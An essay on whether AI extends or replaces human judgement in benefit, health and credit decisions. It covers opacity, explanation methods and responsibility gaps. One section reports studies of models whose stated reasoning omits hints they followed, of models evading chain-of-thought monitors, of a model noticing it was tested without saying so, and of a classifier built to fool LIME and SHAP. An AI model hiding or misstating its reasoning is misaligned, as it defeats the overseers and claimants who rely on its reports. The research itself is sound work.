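# Human responsibility and opaque AI decision-making: does AI extend human judgement or replace it?

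## What does it mean for AI to extend or replace human judgement?

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in decisions about who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment, medical treatment or bail. These consequential decisions change someone's rights, income, health, liberty or opportunities. A person used to make them, perhaps with a rulebook or a points table. Today that person often starts from a software-generated score, ranking or draft, and sometimes no person looks at the file.

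Judgement here means weighing what matters in a particular case and deciding what to do. Calculating a score or forecasting an event is not judgement in this sense, though a person may need the result in order to judge. AI extends human judgement when a person still makes the decision, with better information or more time, and can answer for the outcome. It replaces human judgement when the system's output determines the decision, even if someone formally approves it. The difference can be hard to see in practice because a decision has several parts and software can be involved in any of them.

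### The steps of a decision

Economists and engineers have both broken decisions into steps. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) divides all human activity into data, prediction, judgement, action and outcomes. When a patient comes to a doctor in pain, x-rays and blood tests supply the data, the diagnosis predicts what each treatment would do, and the doctor uses judgement to weigh the options against the patient's age and family circumstances. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives engineers a similar list of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Both schemes leave out choosing an aim at the start and explaining the decision at the end. These steps matter a good deal in decisions about people, so a fuller list has six: choosing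 the aim, gathering facts, predicting, weighing, acting and answering for the result.

Fraud checks on benefit claims show how AI can enter at each step. New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, wait several weeks for their first payment. Meanwhile, they can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance, which they later repay. DWP uses a model to check these requests for fraud. Its official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a supervised machine learning classifier, meaning software that has learned from labelled past cases how to sort new ones.

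The office must first decide its aim, which might be to lose as little money as possible to fraud, to get cash to people before their rent is due, or to balance the two. AI becomes involved when someone turns that aim into a target that a machine can learn. DWP trained its model on data about past fraudulent claims, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. A model with that target measures how closely a claim resembles past fraud, and it doesn't take hardship into account unless someone includes it.

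Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, recounts that applicants for an advance once had to attend a face-to-face meeting. DWP later opened online applications, and the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, put suspected fraud in the first eighteen months at 100,000 claims worth between £98 million and £147 million. An online form is faster, and easier for a claimant who cannot travel, but it fixes beforehand which facts can count. A caseworker may learn in a meeting why someone changed bank accounts last week, while a form with no box for the reason records only the change.

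Machine learning helps most directly with the prediction step. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) defines prediction as using information you have to produce information you do not have. Here, the missing information is whether a request is fraudulent, and the model supplies a risk score in its place. A DWP spokesperson called the model "three times better at identifying fraud risk" but did not say what it was being compared with.

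Even if the score is accurate and puts the chance of fraud at 60 per cent, the office still has to decide whether to pay. Let L be the money it loses by paying a fraudster, and H the harm, in the same units, of refusing an honest claimant. If the probability of fraud is p, paying has an expected loss of pL and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − p)H, so refusing is better only when p is greater than H/(H + L). According to its fairness assessment of the model, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, or roughly £570 each. If the office takes L as £570 and rates the harm to an honest family at the same sum, the threshold is 50 per cent and it refuses the claim. If it rates the harm at three times that sum, the threshold is 75 per cent and it pays. Data about past fraud cannot determine H, so whoever sets the threshold has to judge the harm, and does so for every claimant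 at once.

After a claim is weighed, the office pays, refuses or waits. Staff investigate the claims that the model scores as risky, and the BBC's *Universal Credit* reported that DWP puts payment on hold until they have dealt with the referral. The hold already affects someone who asked for an advance because they had no food, even though no one has yet looked at their file.

Last, someone must give the claimant reasons, listen to objections and correct any mistake. A language model could draft the refusal letter, but the letter provides accountability only if a person takes responsibility for the decision and can explain and change it.

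### From informing to deciding

At any one of these steps software can have more or less influence, and four degrees are worth telling apart.

A system informs when it adds to what a person knows and leaves them to decide what to do next. DWP also has one for the online journal that claimants use to write to their case managers. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that predicts from the words of a message whether it may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can reply to urgent messages sooner. The model sorts about two million messages a month, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). The caseworker still reads the message and decides how to respond. Even this mild help can leave some claimants worse off, because an urgent message that the model misses may wait longer in the queue.

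A system recommends when it proposes a course of action, such as "decline this request". Nothing happens until the caseworker acts, but the caseworker starts with a suggested answer. A system sets a default when its output takes effect unless someone intervenes, as with the hold on payments. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, found a one-sided default in the risk scoring that local councils used for housing and council tax benefits. Officers could raise a score in some circumstances but could not lower one that looked wrong.

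A system makes a decision when its output takes effect with no person involved at that point. Some lenders accept or reject credit applications this way. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that full automation requires someone to specify beforehand which action follows from every possible prediction. People therefore still exercise judgement, but they do so earlier and in general terms, without considering the particular applicant.

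One product can work at several of these degrees at once. The advances model in effect determines who waits, while a DWP employee decides who is refused. Office procedure can also change the degree without any change to the code. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, the result of a three-year inquiry by the legal campaign group Foxglove, concerns a DWP fraud algorithm that it does not name. A caseworker reviews every case, receiving a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores. Foxglove had set out to challenge the algorithm in court but concluded that it does not influence the outcome of the review. The phrase "human in the loop" covers both arrangements, which is a reason to distrust it.

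### What a signature shows

"Real people always make the final call," DWP's spokesperson told reporters about the advances model. That is correct as a description of formal authority, which is the right to decide. Real authority belongs to whoever or whatever determines the result. Agrawal and colleagues took this distinction from earlier work on organisations and built a small model to show how someone can have formal authority without real authority.

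In their model, a person oversees many kinds of case. In each, a hidden consideration may make the machine's suggested action a mistake, and the harm from missing it varies. The more kinds of case the person watches, the less likely they are to notice the hidden consideration in any one of them. They therefore do best to concentrate on the cases with the most at stake and accept the machine's suggestions in the rest. This gives the machine real authority over the remaining cases, including some that the person would have decided better. Limited attention is enough to produce this result, even if the person is neither lazy nor deceived. As cases that call for judgement become more frequent, the person narrows their attention further and leaves a wider range of cases to the machine.

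A caseworker's signature on a refusal establishes who had the right to refuse, but not whether the caseworker weighed anything. Trendall reports that over three years DWP staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high risk, which saved less than £5 million. Judging how often staff departed from the model would also require the number of referrals they approved. DWP's comparison between groups is more informative. The model refers claimants aged 35 and over more often than others, yet staff find those referrals correct less often, so reviewers do seem to depart from the flag for that group at least. The model also refers non-UK nationals more often, but staff reject their referred requests at the same rate as those of UK nationals. Either accurate referrals or reviewers who simply follow the flag would produce that pattern.

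### Calculation and judgement

The fear that calculation might replace judgement is older than machine learning. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program called ELIZA. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords in what a user typed and turning them into questions. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program.

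In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's summary of the book describes deciding as a computation that can be programmed, and choosing as the product of judgement, which takes in emotion and other non-mathematical factors. Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct, but he held that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Evidence that a system is accurate does not answer this objection, because he objected to the basis of the decisions even when they are correct.

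Weizenbaum wrote about what people ought to hand over to machines, whereas the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), wrote about what machines can do. He calls their strength reckoning, which he described in a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, as "the kind of calculative rationality that computers excel at". He defines judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", fitted to the situation. In his view, it requires a thinker who has something at stake and cares about getting the world right. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Scientific American, Smith writes that if a coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled his desk, and would try to correct the mistake.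 The equivalent in the benefits office might be a file that puts a claimant at two addresses on the same day. A reckoning system would include the entry in its calculation, but a caseworker with judgement would wonder whether someone had mistyped it or the claimant had just fled a violent home.

Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation needs judgement, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect little else from one another. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes both fears in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* and holds that AI still lacks judgement in Smith's sense, despite its mathematics medals and fluent conversation. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues the same about language models, on the ground that a model's "judgment" is only a probability distribution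 over the next piece of text. That is a fair description of how the output arises, but it does not settle how good the output is, and a description of people at the level of nerve cells would also leave out judgement.

An obvious objection is that the line between human judgement and what machines can do keeps moving. In the eighteenth century people took feats of mental arithmetic as a mark of genius, but once machines could do sums, people saw arithmetic as drudgery. If judgement is just whatever machines cannot do yet, the word will cover less each year. Agrawal and colleagues' definition allows for this shift. For them, judgement begins where nobody can describe the goal well enough to code it, and each time a person overrides the machine, the machine can learn from the override. They expected machines to take over judgement more slowly where events are rare, where people keep information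 private, and where workers have reason to sabotage the training of their own replacement. Their 2018 work assumed that no machine could yet work out how good or bad an outcome would be, an assumption that now looks dated.

Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, discusses Jev, a commercial model that returns quick, structured verdicts for other software to act on. Organisations can ask such systems whether an application meets a criterion, which of several options ranks highest, or whether a case should go to a supervisor. Hill calls this evaluation and distinguishes it from judgement, which determines what grounds matter, and from authorisation, which determines whether those grounds are enough to commit the organisation. Evaluation can come to take almost no effort while judgement and authorisation still take a lot. More evaluation may also add little evidence. In a study Hill cites,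 nine leading language models acting as judges supplied about as much information as two independent votes.

The objection seriously weakens any boundary that rests on ability alone. It has less force against Weizenbaum's boundary, and less bearing on who may make commitments for the office and who must explain what it did, because people have to settle that among themselves, however good the software is. They can settle it badly. Hill observes that a policy can authorise a whole class of actions in advance, so that no person authorises any one of them at the time. Involving a person does not guarantee judgement either. Smith offered judgement as an ideal, which people can fall short of, and a clerk with a quota may spend all day reckoning instead.

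### Responsibility and dignity

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and people arguing about AI often switch between these meanings. Suppose the office wrongly refuses an advance and the claimant falls behind on rent.

Being responsible for a harm can mean having caused it. The risk score, the form and the caseworker's click all helped cause the harm, so software can be responsible in this limited sense, as a storm can. Responsibility can also mean blame, which ordinarily requires some fault, such as an engineer ignoring a known error or a reviewer not reading the file. It can mean being answerable, so that others can rightly ask the person for reasons. It can also mean having a duty to see that things go well, which a manager has before anything goes wrong.

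These kinds of responsibility can fall on different people. When Sir Peter Schofield, the senior civil servant at DWP, wrote to a parliamentary committee about the advances model, he was answering for it, whether or not he had built it or was to blame for its errors. Whether a harm can leave nobody to blame is a separate dispute. Answerability bears most directly on judgement, because a reviewer who has only copied a score can explain little when the claimant asks why. Weizenbaum saw this difficulty in 1972, when he wrote that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, and that people would therefore have no basis for challenging it.

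Dignity, the other moral term in the debate, is a person's standing not to be treated merely as a thing to process. The idea owes much to Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never use people merely as means. Scoring a claimant does not necessarily violate their dignity, since offices have always sorted files. The problem arises when sorting is all that happens and nothing the claimant could say would change the outcome. Caseworkers have the same standing, and their dignity can suffer in the same way if their job shrinks to confirming what is on the screen.

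### The two theses

The usual argument that AI extends judgement is that algorithms give people more information, and people with more information decide better. Solove and Matsumi call this the "Better Together Argument" in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2016 when it allowed a judge to consult a score for the risk of reoffending because it gave the judge "more complete information". Agrawal and colleagues describe a more favourable example, a pen-like camera that predicts during brain surgery, with more than 90 per cent accuracy, whether tissue is cancerous. The surgeon still decides what to cut, and removes less of the healthy tissue. Defenders of AI often add what Solove and Matsumi call the "Awful Human Argument", that people are biased, inconsistent and slow, and machines decide better. But this second argument more naturally supports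 replacing human judgement than extending it.

Others think AI displaces judgement, even where the people in charge intend it only as support. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argue that people are giving up their judgement willingly and without noticing, so that the calculated answer comes to define what is right. Solove and Matsumi are nearly as pessimistic about decisions concerning people. They write that a tool can predict reoffending but cannot determine how much reoffending should count in sentencing, and that using the tool draws attention towards what it can compute.

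The same tool can extend one person's judgement and replace another's. Agrawal and colleagues found this in Gmail's suggested replies. An executive assistant who drafts answers for a boss loses that task to the software, while a clerk who sends their own emails can write them faster and still chooses what to send. Likewise, a fraud model in a benefits office may apply the policy of the official who sets the threshold to every claim in the country, leaving the caseworker with less to decide.

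## What does an opaque calculation hide, and can explanations reveal it?

To challenge a fraud score, a caseworker needs to know which facts the model used, how it combined them and why a score of that size stops a payment. A system is opaque when the people who use it, are subject to it or supervise it cannot tell how it reached its result. Opacity has several causes, and removing one can leave the others in place.

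### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, named three causes of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity that even experts can't follow.

Some calculations are opaque because organisations choose to keep them secret. Companies hide code from competitors, and fraud offices hide it from applicants who might learn how to get round the checks. Foxglove spent three years investigating a single DWP algorithm. A court or an auditor with the power to demand documents can end this secrecy.

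Publishing the code would not help a claimant who cannot read it or a caseworker who has never studied statistics. They need training, or an independent expert to read it for them.

Complexity is harder to overcome, because even an expert may be unable to follow the calculation. One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Anyone can print the list of weights, but it shows only small numbers beside ordinary words, not a recognizable reason such as a stranger asking for money. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two degrees of this difficulty. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could follow it given enough time, but it has too many connections to trace, or its makers retrain it every few weeks, before anyone can finish reviewing the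 current version. It is opaque in principle if no one could follow it, for instance because its layers have no meaning that a person can identify. Wood and Rebera think that virtually every system that learns from large datasets is opaque in both ways. The claim that these systems are opaque in principle looks too strong, since researchers have begun to find meaning in parts of networks that once seemed unreadable.

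### The choices behind a score

Even if DWP published its fraud model and every caseworker could follow it, someone would still have decided what the model should predict, which errors the office would tolerate and how high a score must be to stop a payment. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the example of a bank that cares more about avoiding bad loans than about judging each borrower correctly. Its system is designed to turn away some people who would have repaid. The rejected borrower learns only that the system rated them a risk.

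People often discover choices of this kind only when something goes wrong. In February 2024 Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of a racially diverse group of people in German army uniforms from 1943. Susienka explains that Google had added hidden instructions favouring diversity to counter the stereotypes that earlier image generators had produced. Few users would have known about the instructions if the pictures had been less absurd.

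Under the rule already given for the advances model, the office stops a claim when the probability of fraud exceeds H/(H + L), where H is the harm of stopping an honest claim and L is the loss from paying a fraudulent one. Only the ratio of H to L matters. If a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If they are equally bad, it is 0.5. Conversely, a threshold t implies a ratio of t/(1 − t). An office that stops claims at 0.2 is therefore treating a missed fraud as four times as bad as a wrongful stop, even if nobody there has said so or thought about it.

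In a hypothetical office, a model scores 400 claims for fraud, giving 300 of them a score of 0.6 and the other 100 a score of 0.9. The scores are calibrated, so 60 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second are fraudulent.

| Threshold | Claims stopped | Honest claims stopped | Frauds stopped | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 130 | 270 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |

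If a missed fraud counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful stop as four, the lower threshold causes 520 units of harm and the higher one 220. If both errors count as one unit, the lower threshold causes 130 and the higher one 190. The right threshold for an office therefore depends on how it weighs the two errors, and the model cannot determine which weighting is correct.

Two offices could run the same model on the same claim, get the same score of 0.6 and explain it in the same words, yet disagree on whether to pay the claimant. No caseworker sees the ratio that made the difference. The ratio is also an average. Stopping a payment does more harm to a family with no food than to one with savings, but a single threshold treats them alike unless someone looks at the file.

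The choice of what to predict can do harm even when the threshold is sensible. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra-care programmes, which had limited places. The algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. But Black patients had poorer access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

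*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so by that measure it was working. An accurate explanation of a low score might have been that the patient's past bills were small, but this would not have alerted anyone to a problem.

These figures describe one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes, and Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. But the mistake could easily recur elsewhere, and more data will not necessarily prevent it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the case and shows that extra information can make the problem worse when a model predicts a stand-in for the real outcome. For example, living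 near a hospital might raise a patient's bills without making the patient sicker. A model that learns this predicts bills more accurately but becomes worse at identifying patients who need care.

People can catch such errors without seeing inside the model, but only if they think to question its target. The 2025 study tested a method called AEquity on records from 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available. The method compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets, and identified which would produce the least bias.

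### Explaining a model from outside

A post-hoc explanation describes how a finished model reached a particular result. One common method, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the model's score among the facts that went into it.

In a hypothetical fraud model, the average score is 0.2. A new bank account alone raises a claimant's score to 0.5, a new address alone raises it to 0.3, and both together raise it to 0.9. The bank account therefore adds 0.3 if SHAP includes it first and 0.6 if SHAP includes it after the address. SHAP averages these and attributes 0.45 to the bank account. The same method attributes 0.25 to the address. The two shares add up to 0.7, the amount by which this claimant's score exceeds the average.

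The sum is correct, but it hides how the two changes interact. Their separate effects on the score add up to 0.4. The other 0.3 appears only when the changes occur together, and SHAP splits it evenly between them. A caseworker may be more likely to think of a claimant who fled a violent home and changed both in the same week if the explanation shows that the combination mattered than if it gives two separate numbers.

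A counterfactual explanation instead shows the claimant what would have changed the outcome, for example, "If your account had been open for three months, we would have paid." This is more useful to someone who wants to reapply, and it reflects the threshold but doesn't justify it. There are usually many such statements, so whoever picks one can choose the least embarrassing.

A model can also be designed to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real records. LIME and SHAP, two explanation methods, feed a model artificial variations of a record and observe how its output changes. The classifier detected these variations and switched to a harmless rule, so the explanations pointed to harmless features.

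The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that explaining opaque models is the wrong approach when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

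Rudin would rather build models that people can read from the start. One example uses a few rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial score that the Wisconsin court had allowed a judge to consult. A defendant can check such rules against the record and find errors, such as a wrong date of birth. They can also object that it is unjust to hold being young and male against someone, which they might never think to do if the calculation were hidden.

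A readable model can save lives too. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues recalled a project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. In the data, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A system that learned this pattern would have recommended treating them at home. The team found the error because one of their models produced rules in plain words. Their neural network was more accurate, but they judged it too risky to use because they could not see what else it had learned.

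Rudin's case is strongest for records with columns for age, income or previous offences, where simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. It is weaker for free text and images. Organisations can't use a short list of rules to interpret a claimant's letter, which is one reason they turn to language models. Even Rudin's rules predict arrest rather than crime, which is as debatable as choosing to predict cost.

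### A language model's stated reasons

Language models seem to offer a way around this opacity because they can explain themselves in ordinary prose. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, in a passage that researchers call a chain of thought. Because this passage is itself output, it may not match the process that produced the answer. Researchers have to test that by experiment, and they have to test separately whether explanations make reviewers more careful.

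In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, the reasoning usually gave a plausible justification for the suggested answer. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is easy to repeat in an office. Staff could change one fact that should not matter, such as a claimant's name, and see whether the recommendation changes even though the stated reasons do not mention the name.

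An AI model can reach the right answer and still give a wrong account of how it did so. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Anthropic researchers traced two parallel processes, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which reports the experiment, suggests that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from human writing and had learned to do arithmetic separately.

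Written reasoning is still worth reading. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that it was much harder for models to hide what they were doing when a task was so difficult that they had to work it out in writing. This protection lasts only as long as models need the writing. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, their explanations may therefore be fluent but show less of the reasoning that produced their answers.

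### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by studying the numbers inside a network while it runs. For their best results, they have also changed the supposed cause and checked whether the output changed, a test that ordinary explanations lack.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got every one right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. The model would have seemed to lack the relevant knowledge to someone reading only its answers. The researchers found that internal signals for harm and refusal combined to turn the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal signal brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. This is good evidence about the cause,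 but it comes from short questions and a small model, and the team asked readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

Other tools turn a model's internal numbers into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes the internal state of the model under study, and the other tries to rebuild that state from the description alone. A description that leaves out too much produces a poor match, so training favours informative descriptions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method showed that the model had sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output.

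That training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, and rewards its truth only indirectly, if at all. The researchers therefore checked their findings by other methods, and anyone relying on such a translation would have to do the same. Progress on related tools is steady but modest. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing, largely by discarding groups of readings that produced noise. Models may also have limited access to their own states. In work from October 2025 listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, researchers planted a concept in a model's internal state and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model correctly identified the concept about a fifth of the time.

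Two leading teams have adopted less ambitious goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems they could solve directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change in December 2026. It had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey says one reason is the decline of written reasoning, which makes tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly more urgent. Another is the growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved, for instance by trying to cover up disallowed actions.

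Benefits offices cannot yet make much use of this progress. A claimant cannot learn why their payment stopped from a monitor that detects hidden motives. Reading a model's internal state also requires access to it, and an office that rents a model over the internet normally sees only its output text. Secrecy then prevents the office from using these methods to understand a complex model.

In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, warned that AI is becoming harder to understand. *AI's Understanding of Humans Has Begun to Outpace Humans' Understanding of AI* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives their three reasons. AI systems increasingly design other AI systems, and they exchange messages that may drift away from human language. They also learn a great deal about people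 from their conversations with them, which could make their output fit what people expect instead of what is true. An explanation shaped this way would be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer would find it convincing. Horvitz and West still think AI can remain understandable if people make understanding a priority alongside capability.

### Doing without an explanation

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. We accept a judge's stated reasons without asking which neurons fired, even though those reasons may be incomplete or wrong. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should have to meet a similar standard, not a higher one.

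Plenty of psychological evidence supports them. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. They gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and almost all denied that position could have influenced them. Their explanations left out an influence on their choice, much as the models' reasoning left out the hint they had followed.

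Given the comparison with human decision-makers, we can't reasonably demand a complete mechanical account of a model's decisions. Models are even easier to test in one respect, because an auditor can run a model a thousand times with one fact changed, which isn't possible with a judge. But people can be held to the reasons they give. If a caseworker refuses a claim because a document is missing, the claimant can supply it, and a manager can ask why the next claim was approved without the same document. A model's reasons don't bind anyone in this way unless someone in the office adopts them. A faulty model can also affect more people than a prejudiced caseworker, because it repeats its mistake in every office that uses it.

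A bolder reply is that proven reliability is enough. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully knowing why it helps. Medicine often has better evidence that a treatment works than of how it works, and London thinks insisting on explanations could keep accurate tools from patients. Chess grandmasters likewise trust engines because the engines win. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes grandmasters learning from engines whose moves are often "too far past the human frontier" for anyone to fully understand.

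But everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. The healthcare algorithm predicted costs reliably, and the pneumonia data accurately recorded who had died under the care hospitals gave at the time. In both cases, the problem was what people meant to do with the prediction. London asks for careful testing of each system for its particular use. This would catch some of these errors, but only after someone has decided what the system is for and measured the right result. A fraud office may be unable to measure that result, since it rarely finds out about fraud in claims it never investigated.

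A reliability figure is also of little use to the individual. In the invented office with a threshold of 0.8, 90 of the 100 stopped claims were fraudulent, which many managers would call a good record. The other ten claimants were honest, but the 90 per cent figure does not help any of them show it.

Wood and Rebera accept that many systems will stay opaque, but argue that people with trained judgement can still use them responsibly. Their main example is military. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing, a detail that could make a human hesitate to shoot. They argue that no list of rules covers every such detail, but an experienced person notices the ones that matter. The same skill can apply to the machine itself. A good operator learns to recognise the small signs that a system is near its limits, much as a handler gets to know an animal.

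They are more cautious about opaque tools than this may suggest, and their default is not to deploy one at all. They treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and stress deplete. A commander facing attacks on several fronts should hand a task to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement for the decisions that matter most, and only after looking for a more predictable system or a subordinate with time to spare. She has delegated too much if she ends the day with plenty of judgement left. She might, for example, let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles but not choose human targets.

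This is sensible advice for an emergency, but it is hard to apply in an office where staff are always short of time. A caseworker with too many files could meet the test for delegation every day. The handler comparison also depends on feedback. A handler soon sees what the dog does, but a caseworker may never learn whether a claimant whose payment stopped was honest, and so could come to feel familiar with the model even as its errors accumulate. Wood and Rebera concede part of this. They say nobody should deploy a system without some grasp of the mistakes it might make, and they offer judgement to supplement explanations and rules, not replace them.

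Their approach also helps the user more than the person the decision is about. A skilled caseworker may rightly sense that a score is wrong and pay the claim. But if the caseworker trusts the score and refuses the claim, a claimant who asks why can learn only that an experienced person found the score believable that day, which gives the claimant nothing to dispute.

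## When a decision shaped by AI does harm, is anyone responsible?

A claimant who can't find out why an office refused a payment may still want to know who is to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, nobody may be to blame. He called this a responsibility gap. Philosophers have debated ever since whether such gaps exist, how many kinds there are and whether they are always bad.

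### Matthias's argument

Matthias started from the common idea that responsibility requires knowledge and control, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, explain. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could foresee what would happen.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine have neither, because the machine changes its behaviour with experience.
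3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm.

Society must then give up either learning machines or the expectation that a person will answer for what those machines do. Matthias did not think giving up the machines was realistic.

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its builders have made missed cancers very unlikely but have taken much less care over false alarms, which can cause a healthy person great expense and distress. When the system raises a false alarm, nobody intended it or could have predicted it for that patient.

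The first premise is too strict, because we often blame people for harm they failed to foresee. If a driver never has his brakes checked and they fail, we blame him for the crash even though he didn't expect it, because he should have foreseen the risk. The premise is plausible only if it requires that the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

That change is a problem for the claim that makers and users lack foresight. Suppose a hospital's system wrongly reports cancer in 2 per cent of healthy patients. If the hospital screens 5,000 healthy people, it should expect about 100 false alarms. It cannot name the 100 in advance, but it can arrange a second test before anyone operates. If it doesn't, there is someone to blame. Matthias's own example counts against him, because the builders chose which error to guard against.

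People also control the decision to deploy an unpredictable system. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but he had control when he chose to drive. This argument resolves many supposed gaps in responsibility, though not all of them. Deploying a system is blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable, and a hospital may reasonably buy one that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors. The argument also places responsibility on whoever chose the system, who is often not the person using it, as when a radiologist uses a system that her employer chose.

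When a decision shaped by AI does harm, an organisation may be responsible even if no individual is. Few people dispute that the AI system itself cannot take the blame. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) note in *No One to Blame* that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, or make it feel remorse. Nobody can imprison a company either, but courts still order companies to pay.

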